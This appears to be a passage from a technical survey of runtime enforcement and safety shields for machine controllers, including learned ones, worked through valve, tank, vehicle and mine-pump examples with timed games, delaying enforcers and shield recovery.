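A learned controller that steers a machine by feedback violates this assumption at almost every tick. Delaying a command changes what the machine does, which changes the next observation and so the next command. The TiPEX tests could not reveal this effect because they used random sequences, which did not change in response to delays.

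Enforcement remains sound because the proof covers every possible input, including whatever the controller does in response to a delay. But a command sequence can satisfy the requirement and still control the machine badly. The controller chooses each command for the state it observed, and that state may have changed by the time a delayed command reaches the machine. A car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in half a second, so a steering command delayed by that long takes effect 7.5 metres past the intended point.

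A controller may even reverse a command before the enforcer has released it. Suppose the controller opens the valve at 0, issues *close* at 2 and, after a new reading, issues *open* at 2.5. An enforcer for R1 that only delays has to release the *close* at 3 and the *open* afterwards. R1 holds, but the valve closes and reopens even though the controller's latest command from 2.5 onwards was *open*. Dropping both commands would have been better. The 2014 enforcer can't drop anything, and the 2016 rules forbid dropping a command that could still be part of a correct output.

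Delaying commands causes more trouble when the controller issues one at every tick. At ten ticks a second, a one-second hold puts ten commands in the queue. Under the 2014 rule that gaps between commands may not shrink, every later command would also arrive at least one second late. If gaps may shrink, the enforcer can catch up, but it sends a burst of outdated commands to do so.

Another problem is that the machine receives no commands while the enforcer delays them. In the tutorial example, it receives nothing until time 6. A database can wait that long, but a walking robot may fall within a second if its motors receive no new commands. The controller may also treat the lack of response as a failure and repeat its command, which could explain the second *op1* in the example. The enforcer drops that repetition, but under a requirement that permits repetitions, it would store them and later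 release them all.

### Commands that can wait

Delay remains suitable for commands that will still be appropriate a little later, such as starting a batch in a chemical plant. If the vessel has to rest for 10 minutes between batches and the controller issues *start* after 9, waiting another minute normally doesn't affect the batch, provided that the ingredients keep. Delay also suits phase changes at a traffic signal. If a green light has to last at least 7 seconds and the controller requests a change after 4, the enforcer can hold the request for 3 seconds. The queues at the junction will have changed a little, but the change will usually still be appropriate.

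In both cases the machine is also safe in its present state, so waiting creates no new danger, which isn't true of braking. Steering and motor commands fail the first test because they depend on a state that changes within fractions of a second.

According to the 2012 paper, its enforcer can be adapted to delay commands only up to a fixed limit. If the limit were half a second, the enforcer would drop any valve command that had to wait longer.

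For a controller that chooses a command at every tick, it may be better to drop early commands than to store them. An enforcer for R1 could drop each early *close*. If the controller still selects *close* after 3 seconds, the new command will be based on a current observation and come at most one tick late. Otherwise, the valve will stay open. This approach breaks the rule that an enforcer should drop an event only when no delay could make it acceptable. It also fails for a controller that issues each command once and doesn't check whether the machine carried it out.

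## Events the enforcer cannot control

The delaying enforcers described so far can hold back every event they receive. This is realistic for commands, which are called *controllable* events. But a high-level alarm, a train's arrival or a pedestrian's step into the road has already happened by the time the enforcer detects it. Such events are *uncontrollable*, meaning that the enforcer can observe them but cannot delay, drop or cause them.

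Uncontrollable events make the usual definition of transparency impossible to satisfy. They can also turn a harmless command into a violation seconds after the enforcer releases it, so the enforcer has to consider everything that might happen next before releasing a command.

### From transparency to compliance

A delaying enforcer is transparent if it outputs the same events in the same order, only later. Suppose the valve opens at 0, the controller issues *close* at 2 and the alarm sounds at 2.5. Because of R1, the enforcer holds the *close* until 3, so the input order *close*, *alarm* becomes *alarm*, *close* in the output. To preserve the order, the enforcer would have to postpone the alarm until 3 as well, but it cannot change the fact that the water reached the sensor at 2.5. On this input, no enforcer can satisfy both R1 and transparency.

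Renard, Falcone, Rollet, Jéron and Marchand therefore replace transparency with *compliance*. An early version of their framework appeared in *Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* (2015), and the full theory followed in *Optimal enforcement of (timed) properties with uncontrollable events* (2017). A compliant enforcer obeys two rules:

- Controllable events leave in the order in which they arrived, and none leaves before it arrived. The enforcer may still be holding the most recent ones.
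- Uncontrollable events all appear in the output, each at the moment it occurred.

In the untimed version of the theory, the second rule means that if the enforcer has released E(σ) and an uncontrollable event u arrives, E(σ) followed by u must be a prefix of E(σ·u). The enforcer may release further commands after u but can't insert any before it. As before, the output must also be optimal, meaning that the enforcer releases as many commands as possible, as early as possible.

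Compliance allows the enforcer to delay a command until after an alarm, which can be harmful. For example, a person might enter the work area while the enforcer is holding a controller's command to start a robot arm. Releasing *start* afterwards would still be compliant. Only the requirement can forbid this release, so the people who write the requirement have to include every uncontrollable event that could make a waiting command dangerous.

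### Writing to a locked device

The framework's running example is a storage device shared by several users. *GREP* (Renard, Rollet and Falcone, 2017) uses the same example to present its enforcement tool. After authenticating, a user may write only if the device has been unlocked for at least 2 time units. Someone else locks and unlocks the device, so *LockOn* and *LockOff* are uncontrollable. *Auth* is also uncontrollable, so the enforcer can delay only *Write*.

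The automaton has one clock, x, which every *LockOff* resets. It starts in a non-accepting location, and *Auth* leads from there to Unlocked. *LockOn* and *LockOff* then switch between Unlocked and Locked, both accepting. A *Write* is allowed only in Unlocked when x ≥ 2; any other *Write* leads to a trap location.

| Time | Arrives | What the device receives | What the enforcer holds afterwards |
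|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auth | Auth | nothing |
| 2 | LockOn | LockOn | nothing |
| 4 | Write | nothing | one Write |
| 5 | LockOff | LockOff | one Write, planned for 7 |
| 6 | LockOn | LockOn | one Write, plan cancelled |
| 7 | Write | nothing | two Writes |
| 8 | LockOff | LockOff | two Writes, planned for 10 |
| 10 | nothing | Write, Write | nothing |

At time 5, the enforcer schedules the *Write* for release at 7. The *LockOn* at 6 makes that impossible, so the enforcer puts the *Write* back at the front of its queue. The 2014 enforcer never revised a release time, because no event could overtake the ones it had scheduled. With uncontrollable events, the enforcer may have to revise a release time at any point before it releases the command.

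### Where the guarantee begins

In this example, any event other than *Auth* in the starting location leads to the trap. If the other party unlocks the device before the user has authenticated, the enforcer has to let the *LockOff* through, which permanently violates the requirement. An enforcer that could only delay and drop commands was sound for every input because it could fall back on an acceptable beginning of the run. This fallback no longer works when the environment can violate the requirement by itself.

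The 2017 theory therefore guarantees soundness only once the run reaches a state from which the enforcer can keep the requirement satisfiable whatever the environment does. In the storage example, that happens at the first *Auth*, if nothing came before it. Afterwards, *Auth*, *LockOn* and *LockOff* always lead to accepting locations, and the enforcer controls every *Write*. Until the guarantee begins, the enforcer passes uncontrollable events and stores commands. GREP reports "WIN" at the end of a run if the output satisfied the requirement and "LOSS" if it did not.

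An engineer who restarts the valve enforcer faces the same limit. If the valve has just opened and the alarm has been on for 8 seconds, the enforcer can't guarantee both R1 and R2 until the valve has closed. The designer has to solve a game to find the states in which a guarantee is possible.

### A game with clocks

*On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems* (Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis) computes real-time controllers by finding winning strategies in *timed games*. A timed game is a timed automaton in which each transition belongs to one of two players. Here, the enforcer takes the transitions for commands, and the environment takes those for events the enforcer cannot control.

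In *Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata*, Asarin, Maler and colleagues let time pass only while both players wait, and either player may act whenever the guard of one of its transitions holds. An enforcer set to close the valve after 3 seconds must therefore allow for a possible alarm after 1 second. *On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Dense-Time Systems* adds that the passage of time can help either player. In the valve game it helps both at once, because x approaches the 3 seconds required before the valve may be closed while y approaches the 10-second deadline for closing it.

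A *strategy* specifies, for each state, which commands the enforcer may issue and whether it may wait. It is *winning* if no run that follows it reaches a violation, whatever the environment does. The *winning region* is the set of states from which a winning strategy exists. For safety properties, the strategy needs only the current state, as Cassez, Larsen and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*.

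The rules must also stop a player from winning by making infinitely many moves in a finite time, since an enforcer that did so would never reach its deadline. Asarin and colleagues exclude this by requiring every cycle of transitions to take time. In the valve game, the enforcer can't do this because each opening lasts at least 3 seconds. A short minimum time between *alarm* and *clear* would prevent the environment from doing it too.

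### Working backwards from violations

Without clocks, the calculation is short. Cassez and colleagues call a state a *controllable predecessor* of a set T if the enforcer has a command there such that this command, and every move the environment could make instead, leads into T. Write CPre(T) for all such states, and let S be the set of states in which the requirement is not yet violated. Then

W₀ = S, and Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ CPre(Wᵢ).

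W₁ contains the states from which the enforcer can avoid a violation for at least one round, W₂ those from which it can do so for at least two, and so on. Each iteration removes the states from which the environment can force the run out of the previous set. One iteration is not enough, because removing a state can make other states that lead to it unsafe. With finitely many states, the removals eventually stop, and the remaining states form the winning region.

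With clocks, the enforcer can also wait, so Asarin and colleagues add a test for whether waiting is safe. Waiting is safe if every state along the way is safe, including those the environment could switch to in the meantime, and if the enforcer can either wait forever or reach a moment when it has a safe command. If waiting would only postpone a violation, the enforcer can no longer prevent it.

The clocks x and y can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot check the states one by one and instead works with *zones*. A zone is a set of clock values defined by inequalities that compare a clock, or the difference between two clocks, with a whole number, such as x ≥ 3 or y − x ≤ 7. Asarin and colleagues also allow these inequalities to be combined with "and", "or" and "not". If no constant in the inequalities exceeds k, the largest constant in the automaton, there are only finitely many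 zones.

The paper then shows that every operation in the backward calculation turns zones into zones. This covers combining sets, undoing a clock reset, moving back in time and applying the waiting test. Each round therefore yields one of finitely many sets and can only shrink the previous set, so the calculation ends. However, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the automaton.

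### Solving the valve game

Let h be the minimum time in R1 and d the deadline in R2, which have been 3 and 10 seconds so far. As before, x measures the time since the valve opened, and y the time since the alarm started. The enforcer can open the valve, and can close it once x ≥ h. The environment can start and clear the alarm.

1. At the start, every state counts as safe except those where the valve is open, the alarm is on and y > d.
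2. Take an open valve with the alarm on and x < h. The enforcer has to wait another h − x seconds before it may close the valve, and the deadline leaves d − y seconds. If h − x is greater than d − y, the environment wins by leaving the alarm on, so the program removes the state. Opening the valve 8 seconds into an alarm leads to such a state.
3. Take an open valve with the alarm off. The environment can sound the alarm immediately, which gives the enforcer d seconds. The program removes the state if h − x > d. With h = 3 and d = 10 this never happens.
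4. The next round removes nothing. A closed valve is always safe, because the enforcer can keep it closed.

The winning region follows from these rounds.

| Valve | Alarm | The state is winning if | Commands that the enforcer must block or issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | off | always | block *open* if h > d |
| Closed | on | always | block *open* if y > d − h |
| Open | off | x ≥ h − d | block *close* while x < h |
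| Open | on | y ≤ d and y − x ≤ d − h, or x ≥ h and y ≤ d | block *close* while x < h; issue it by y = d |

Opening is thus safe only if h ≤ d and any active alarm is at most d − h seconds old. For h = 3 and d = 10, the age limit is 7 seconds, as found earlier by hand. The two clocks advance at the same rate, so y − x stays constant while the valve is open and the alarm continues. If the valve opens during an alarm that never clears, the outcome is therefore already determined when the valve opens.

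The game also determines when the enforcer has to act. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) use this kind of game to build shields for learned controllers. They identify the states in the winning region where any further delay would lead out of it. In one such state, the valve is open, the alarm is on and y = 10, so the enforcer has to issue *close* by the tenth second.

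Now suppose d is 2 and h is still 3. If the valve opens at time 0 and the alarm sounds at 0.5, R2 requires the valve to be closed at 2.5, but R1 requires it to stay open until 3. The environment can do this after any opening, so the only safe strategy is never to open the valve. A valve that has already been open for one second would be safe, because an alarm from then on leaves enough time, but it would have to pass through the unsafe first second to reach that state. Cassez and colleagues mention that backward calculation does work on such unreachable states that methods searching forwards from the start can avoid.

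### GREP

A delaying enforcer can use the same theory to decide when to release stored commands. For ordering requirements, *Runtime Enforcement Using Büchi Games* (2017) computes these decisions before the run, so the enforcer has less to do during it. GREP, a tool of about 6,000 lines of C, extends the method to timing requirements.

GREP first divides the automaton's clock values into zones. Ordinary verification tools connect one zone to another if at least one state in the first can reach the second. GREP connects them only if every state in the first can, because otherwise a decision might be right for some clock values in a zone and wrong for others.

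Second, it builds the game graph. Each node consists of a location, a zone, a sequence of stored commands and the player whose turn it is. The graph for the storage device has 36 nodes. The enforcer can release the first stored command or pass the turn. The environment can produce an uncontrollable event, deliver a new command from the controller or let time pass.

Third, it solves the game, with a slightly different objective than in the valve game. For a requirement such as "the run ends with the valve closed", the enforcer may pass through non-accepting locations as long as it can keep returning to an accepting one. This is known as a *Büchi* objective. During the run, GREP tracks the current node in the graph and releases commands only if they lead to winning nodes.

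Renard and colleagues compared GREP with TiPEX on the three kinds of requirement from TiPEX's own tests, using 100 random inputs of 1,000 events each. GREP handled many events in less than 10 microseconds, while TiPEX needed at least a millisecond. Part of the difference is because TiPEX is written in Python. TiPEX doesn't support uncontrollable events, so none of the three requirements included them, and the comparison doesn't measure how much processing time they add.

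GREP also slowed down on some inputs for the safety property as stored commands accumulated. Before releasing a command, it checks whether waiting would let it release more commands in total, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. A faster mode skips this check and releases each command as soon as doing so is safe, but it may release fewer commands for some requirements.

GREP can delay commands but not insert them, which makes it a poor fit for R2. In its game, the environment also determines whether the controller will ever issue another command. If GREP released an *open* with no *close* in its queue, the environment could sound the alarm and never deliver the *close*. GREP's rules would therefore require it to hold each *open* until the matching *close* arrived. If the controller issued *open* at 0 seconds and *close* at 60 seconds, the valve would stay shut for the first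 60 seconds and then open for 3. R1 and R2 would both hold, but the tank would receive 3 seconds of inflow instead of 60.

Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* that enforcers based on timed automata have mostly been limited to storing and delaying events, which does not suit systems that must react continually. Their enforcer can insert commands at any moment, so in the valve game it can let the *open* through at 0.

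### Is the adversary too strong?

With d = 2, the enforcer keeps the valve closed forever because an alarm might sound within a second of opening and then stay on, even though this may never have happened on a real tank. A strategy designed for an adversary that always picks the worst moment can stop a machine from doing useful work, and the water in the tank is not an adversary.

Cassez and colleagues illustrate uncontrollable events with a juggler who has to keep two plates spinning on sticks. A mosquito sometimes touches a plate, and each touch takes one second off the time before the plate falls. The mosquito flies at random, but a strategy that works whatever it does also works for random flight, so the juggler doesn't need to know how mosquitoes behave. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every case without assuming that the environment is hostile.

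This justifies the method but doesn't reduce its drawbacks. A stronger defence is that the algorithm by Asarin and colleagues produces the most permissive winning strategy, which forbids a command only if the environment in the model could then force a violation. If the enforcer is too cautious, the model allows the environment to do too many things, and a designer can remove some of them.

The juggler example assumes that after touching a plate, the mosquito is frightened and stays away for at least D seconds. If D were 0, the mosquito could touch a plate five times in an instant and bring it down, and no strategy would help the juggler. Whether the juggler can win therefore depends on the assumed value of D.

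For the valve with d = 2, it is enough to assume that the alarm never sounds during the first second after an opening. If it sounds after exactly one second, the enforcer can still close the valve in time, at 3 seconds. Opening is then safe again whenever the alarm is off. Engineers could support this assumption with measurements, for instance by showing that the inflow needs at least 5 seconds to raise the water to the sensor from the highest level at which the controller may open the valve. But if somebody fills the tank through a second pipe and the alarm sounds 0.4 seconds after opening, R2 requires the valve to be closed by 2.4 seconds, while R1 doesn't allow closing it before 3. The enforcer detects the failed assumption immediately, but the valve is already open, and one of the requirements will be violated unless the alarm clears in time.

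Some other assumptions about when alarms clear don't help the enforcer. Suppose, with h = 3 and d = 10 again, that every alarm clears within 12 seconds. Opening the valve 8 seconds into an alarm is still unsafe, since the alarm may outlast the ten-second deadline. The assumption helps only if the limit is 10 seconds or less, and then R2 never restricts the valve. Filippidis and Murray, in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, give an algorithm that constructs assumptions when several agents can reach their goals only by relying on one another. These are fairness assumptions, which say that something happens eventually or repeatedly, without a time limit, so assuming that the alarm eventually clears doesn't help with a ten-second deadline.

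Assumptions about the car ahead can greatly reduce the distance at which a following car must start braking. Sarwar and colleagues require a gap of more than 10 metres, let the following car brake at up to 3 m/s², and assume that the car ahead keeps a constant speed of 13.9 m/s. If the following car drives at 20 m/s, it uses up 6.1² / (2 × 3), or about 6 metres of the gap, while slowing to the other car's speed, so it can start braking at just over 16 metres. If the car ahead could stop dead, the following car would need 20² / (2 × 3), or about 67 metres, to stop, and would have to start braking at about 77 metres. A weaker assumption, that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², reduces this only to about 65 metres. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that the car ahead never brakes, which a following car should not rely on.

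A designer can instead replace the opponent with probabilities. The enforcer then allows a command if the chance of a violation is small enough. Suppose alarms on the tank with d = 2 occur at random, once an hour on average, and always last longer than 2 seconds. The chance that one falls within the first second after an opening is about 1 in 3,600. At 100 openings a day, R2 or R1 would fail about 10 times a year. Allowing these openings at least lets the tank be filled, and the failure rate may be acceptable for a requirement that protects the valve from wear.

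This gives up the guarantee for any single run, and the figure is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Here they are probably too optimistic, because opening the valve raises the water, so high-level alarms don't occur independently of openings. A learned controller can make the error larger. If its training rewards a full tank, it may open the valve mostly when the level is just below the sensor, where an alarm in the first second is far more likely than the hourly average suggests. Engineers would have to measure the alarm rate again after every retraining. A bound on how fast the water can rise would still hold under the new controller, as long as the pipes and the pump stayed the same.

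## Shields before and after a learned controller

GREP and the other delaying enforcers store commands, but a shield responds in the same tick by sending the machine either the controller's command or a safe substitute. Software computes the shield's responses in advance by solving a game against the environment.

A shield can act before or after the controller. A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of safe commands to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the controller's chosen command and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues construct both kinds from the same game.

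### A water tank with a three-second valve

The running example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out every second whether the valve is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting, open or closed, must last at least three seconds. The controller tries to save energy. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so the controller has to learn this by trial and error. The shield does not account for energy use. Building it takes five steps, with time measured in one-second ticks.

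1. Software translates the requirement into a *safety automaton*, whose states record the valve's position and how many ticks ago it last changed.
2. Engineers write a coarse model of the tank as a second automaton. The model may allow behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must allow everything the real tank can do.
3. Software combines the two automata into a game. At each tick the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks a command. The controller loses if the requirement fails while the tank is behaving as the model allows.
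4. Software computes the winning region W by working backwards from the losing states.
5. Software reads the safe commands off W.

In game state g, after observation l, the safe commands are

A(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows command a. The pre-shield sends this whole set to the controller. The post-shield passes the controller's command if it belongs to the set, and otherwise sends a member of the set that the designer has fixed in advance.

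For this tank, the shield blocks every opening above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, 2 litres a second could flow in for three seconds with nothing flowing out, and the tank would reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. If the valve closed at 3 litres, all 3 could drain away before it was allowed to open again. This might not happen, since the outflow may be zero, but the model permits it, so the shield has to prevent it.

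Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given the model. It blocks a command only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, that command could lead to a violation whatever the controller did afterwards.

The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the observations contradict the model, for instance because a second pipe is filling the tank, the game moves to a *paradise state*, which counts as a permanent win for the controller. The shield then allows every command. This is consistent with the proof, but the protection ends just when something unexpected has happened.

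### Counting ticks instead of reading clocks

The tank's game has 602 states, including an error state and a paradise state. Six valve situations (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three ticks) times 100 water levels would account for the other 600. The automaton has no clock, so it represents three seconds by moving through one state per tick.

The number of states grows quickly as the ticks get shorter. At ten ticks a second, the valve needs 60 situations instead of 6. The water now changes by at most 0.2 litres per tick, so the model also needs finer levels, perhaps 1,000 of them. That makes 60,000 states, a hundred times as many for a tenfold increase in tick rate. Adding a ten-second alarm timer like the one in R2 multiplies the total by about a hundred again, to 6 million.

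A timed automaton expresses the same limits with the clock constraints x ≥ 3 and y ≤ 10, whatever the tick rate. Its game is harder to solve in theory, but its size doesn't depend on how often the controller acts. Clocks measure only time, so the water level would still need its own model.

### A timed post-shield

Bloem and colleagues build shields directly from timed automata. A controller can miss a deadline by staying silent, so their post-shield must sometimes act when the controller has issued no command.

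1. A monitor for the requirement reads the controller's outputs and enters an error location if they violate it.
2. A copy of this monitor reads the shield's outputs instead. To keep the two apart, the copy uses primed names, such as *close′* for a *close* that the shield sends to the valve.
3. A control automaton sets out what the shield may do. Before any error, it may only copy the controller's outputs (*pre-fault actions*). After an error, it may send any output at any time (*post-fault actions*). It may also send an output of its own when any further delay would leave the winning region, even if no error has occurred (*last-chance actions*).
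4. The two monitors and the control automaton, running side by side, form a timed game. The shield loses if the second monitor reaches its error location. The first monitor may reach its own, because the controller is allowed to make mistakes as long as they don't reach the machine.
5. A solver, Uppaal Tiga, computes a winning strategy, which removes every transition that leaves the winning region. Several safe outputs may remain in a given state, and the shield may use any of them.

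*Uppaal Tiga* handles games whose only continuous quantities are clocks. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a newer tool from the same family for machines with continuous physical motion, including those whose controllers act at irregular times.

The earlier valve example, with R1 and R2, illustrates the three kinds of action. The valve opens at time 0, and the alarm sounds at 4 and stays on, so the valve must close by 14.

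| What the controller does after opening | What the shield does | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| issues *close* at 9 | passes it at 9 | pre-fault |
| issues nothing | issues *close* at 14 | last-chance |
| issues *close* at 2 | keeps the valve open, then closes it at some time from 3 to 14 | post-fault |

Bloem and colleagues call their guarantee of minimal interference *no unnecessary deviation*. An output is correct if it leads to a state in the winning region. The shield must leave the controller's outputs unchanged in any run where every output is correct and the run never enters a state from which any delay would leave the winning region.

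The second condition is needed because the shield can't observe what the controller is about to do. At time 14, a controller that has issued nothing may be about to issue *close*, or it may have crashed. Waiting to find out would violate R2 if it has crashed. The definition therefore lets the shield act at the time limit, even though the controller has made no mistake yet and might never have.

The definition also doesn't specify what happens after an error. Once the controller has issued the early *close* at 2, the basic timed shield may keep control indefinitely. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues interferes less. After replacing a command, it updates its state to reflect the command it sent, then checks the controller's next command from that state.

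### Waiting as an item on the list

A timed pre-shield is simpler to build than a post-shield because it doesn't need to compare the controller's outputs with its own. Bloem and colleagues combine one monitor with a control automaton that can issue any output at any time, then solve the resulting game. The shield lists the outputs that the strategy permits, and this list must contain all correct outputs and no others.

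In continuous time, the controller can also wait, which is safe only as long as no deadline is about to expire. The shield therefore treats waiting as another item on the list. If waiting is not listed, the controller must issue one of the listed commands immediately. The list for the valve in the earlier run changes as follows, omitting commands that would only repeat the valve's present position.

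| Time | State of the valve | What the controller may choose |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 until 3 | open for less than 3 seconds | wait |
| from 3 until 14 | open for at least 3 seconds | close, wait |
| 14 | open, with the alarm on for 10 seconds | close |
| after closing at 14, until the alarm clears | closed | wait |
| after the alarm clears | closed | open, wait |

The list can change without any event, as it does at 3. The shield therefore computes in advance which zones of clock values the run will pass through if no event occurs, and which commands are safe in each. When the run reaches the end of a zone, the shield checks whether any later zone has a safe command. If so, it sends the list for the next zone. Otherwise, it sends the current list again without the option to wait.

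A pre-shield lets the controller choose among the safe commands, so it preserves more of what the controller has learned about performance than a post-shield does. But it works only if the controller chooses only from the safe commands. This is easy to ensure in reinforcement learning, where the program can remove unsafe commands before the policy picks one. A controller that can't be modified needs a post-shield, which requires access only to the controller's outputs.

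The difference matters more for deadlines. If the controller crashes at 13, the pre-shield's list at 14 contains only *close*, but nothing selects it, so the valve stays open. A post-shield would close the valve itself. A pre-shield alone can therefore enforce minimum times on any controller that chooses only from its list, but it can enforce a deadline only if the controller also answers in time.

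### Which safe command to send

When a post-shield rejects a command, there may be several safe replacements. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the controller submit several ranked commands instead of one. The shield takes the highest-ranked safe command and chooses its own only if none is safe.

For numerical commands, a natural choice is the safe value closest to the controller's output. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends shields from yes-or-no propositions to conditions on numbers. In one example, if the input is below 10, the next output must be above 9, and if the input is 10 or more, the output must not exceed the input. When an input of 5 is followed by an input of 10, the output must therefore be above 9 and at most 10. If the controller outputs 11, the shield replaces it with 10, the only whole number that satisfies both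 conditions.

The closest value isn't always the best. A small correction to a mobile robot's steering may keep it just clear of an obstacle at every tick without ever letting it get past. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, choose the closest value for such a robot and point out that this guarantees nothing about long-run performance. How to choose the best replacement is still an open problem.

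### Giving control back after an error

The basic timed post-shield may keep control after a single error, so Bloem and colleagues add a version that must hand control back to the controller. The shield can do this safely at any time because it continues to check outputs. But the machine state assumed by the controller may no longer match the one tracked by the shield, and then the controller's next commands may also be wrong.

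Suppose the valve opens at 0, the controller issues *close* at 2 and the shield keeps the valve open. The controller's internal state may now record the valve as closed, or as open with its timer still running from 0, or the controller may have restarted its timer at 2. The shield can't observe that state, so it has to infer it from the controller's later outputs.

The shield uses *fault models* to decide when to return control to the controller after an error. Each fault model contains two copies of the requirement's automaton, one for behaviour before the error and one for behaviour after it, connected by a single transition that represents the error. Possible errors include jumping to the wrong location, wrongly resetting a clock, failing to reset one and swapping the values of two clocks. During recovery, the shield runs all the fault models alongside the controller and discards any that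 cannot produce the controller's behaviour. It returns control once the location and clock values in all the remaining models match those in its own monitor.

In the valve example, assume that *open* and *close* must also alternate. The shield closes the valve at time 3, and the controller issues *open* at time 4. A controller that still recorded the valve as open would not have issued *open*, so only the first explanation remains. The shield passes the *open* through. The remaining model and the shield's monitor then both have the valve open with x = 0, so the shield can return control at time 4.

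The solver can look for a strategy that guarantees recovery either eventually or within a chosen time T. Both guarantees assume that the controller makes exactly one error, which fits one of the fault models, and behaves correctly before and after it. Bloem and colleagues call such an error *transient*.

Even then, a recovery strategy may be impractical or impossible to find. The number of models needed to cover every transient fault of a given type grows exponentially. If an error can wrongly reset any combination of ten clocks, for example, there are 1,023 cases, and each additional model enlarges the game. Recovery is impossible if the error changes a clock that the requirement never resets, such as one that measures the time since the machine was installed. The controller's value and the shield's value then advance at the same rate, so the difference between them never disappears.

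### Errors that come back

The assumption of a single transient error is reasonable for a disturbance such as a brief electrical fault, but much less plausible for a trained policy. After training, the policy makes the same choice, or draws from the same probabilities, whenever it receives the same observation. If it closes the valve too early because its observation omits the time since opening, it will do so again after the next opening.

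Training behind a shield can even preserve such errors. When a post-shield replaces a command, the training program must still record a reward for the command that the policy originally chose. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss recording either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, training does not discourage the unsafe command, which may well become part of the optimal policy because the shield always replaces it with a safe one.

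Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often shields had to intervene. In their simulation of a mine, a trained controller operates a pump that must run after high water and stop after methane, because pumping could ignite the gas. Two of their fixed shields replaced the controller's command in 40% of steps, a third did so in 1%, and an adaptive shield did so in 19%. These rates show that a shield may have to correct a policy repeatedly. They don't measure how often a policy errs under familiar conditions, because the tests deliberately broke an assumption that had held during training, and the controllers had trained with their shields in place.

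Repeated errors invalidate the recovery guarantee but not the safety guarantee, which holds for any controller. A second error can lead the shield to discard the correct fault model, or all of them. The formal condition for recovery ignores discarded models, so it is satisfied when no models remain, even though the shield then has no estimate of the controller's state.

Many learned controllers may not need this form of recovery. A policy that keeps no memory and reads the valve's true position and timer at every tick can't carry over an error about them, so the shield can correct one command and accept the next, as the tick-based shield does. Fault models are more relevant to controllers that keep a record of the past, such as recurrent neural networks. But a network's internal values needn't correspond to the locations and clocks of any automaton, so it is unclear what a complete set of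 fault models would look like.

### Requirements that change during operation

All these shields enforce a requirement that engineers fixed before the machine started. But a robot exploring an unfamiliar building keeps discovering obstacles, and each one adds a place it must not enter. Computing a new shield from scratch every time could take too long, and there are too many possible arrangements of obstacles to prepare a shield for each in advance. Corsi and colleagues divide the robot's surroundings into a grid, and even with the coarsest grid they tried, 400 cells may or may not contain an obstacle, which gives 2^400 arrangements.

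They instead compute one shield per cell in advance, 400 in total, and combine the relevant ones while the robot moves. They first keep only the commands that all of these shields allow, but this can lead to states with no safe command. For example, separate shields for R1 and R2 would both let the valve open 8 seconds into an alarm, and two seconds later they would have no safe command in common. The second step therefore removes such states, along with every command that could lead to one, until each remaining state has a safe command. For the valve, this would recover the 7-second limit.

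Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. In 70 randomly generated navigation problems, adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing them. Adaptation is still slow for a robot whose model advances in ticks of 0.1 seconds. Without faster computation, a real robot would have to slow down or continue under its old shield while waiting for the new one.

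Replacing a shield is risky because the new one may take over in a state from which the requirement can't be satisfied, as can happen when the valve enforcer is restarted during an alarm. Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem for the robot by treating everything beyond its field of view as an obstacle, so every shield keeps the robot within an area it has already seen. If the robot's current position is unsafe under the new shield, the old one stays in use until the robot reaches a position from which the new one works. The proof assumes that the obstacles stand still, so it doesn't cover people walking through the building. In some simulations, the robot got stuck because of this caution.

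*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) allows changes to both goals and prohibitions. Its post-shield can, for example, make a robot return repeatedly to a charging station. The shield shifts the learned policy's probabilities towards moves that make progress. An operator can strengthen this effect when the battery is low and weaken it when the robot should concentrate on its task. Because the shield stores a compact description of many winning strategies rather than a single one, it can often continue after an actuator fails or someone adds a requirement. But its goals have no time limits, so although the robot will eventually reach the charger, its battery may run out first.

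In other cases the requirement stays the same and the shield's model of the system becomes more precise. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train whose response to its controls is uncertain. The shield begins with wide bounds on the unknown quantities and tightens them as it measures the train's actual acceleration. It can then allow more commands, because it no longer has to block those that would be unsafe only on a train that behaves differently.

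New observations can also show that a requirement is impossible to meet. The mine-pump shield of Georgescu and colleagues starts from the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the pump has to run because of the water and stop because of the gas. The program detects the broken assumption, pauses normal operation and searches for weaker assumptions under which a shield exists. If there are none, it also weakens the requirement, in this case so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane. The adaptive shield met this revised requirement in every test, while a fixed shield for the original requirement failed once the two conditions coincided.

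The perfect score applies to the revised requirement, which lets the mine flood while methane is present. Most engineers would probably accept that, since an explosion is worse than high water. But the program found the change by searching for a requirement that could be satisfied, without any measure of how bad a flood or an explosion would be. For a real mine, engineers would need to decide in advance which rules the program may relax. They would also need a safe way to run the pump during the pause for the search, because the water keeps rising.

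## Clock ticks, continuous time and physical motion

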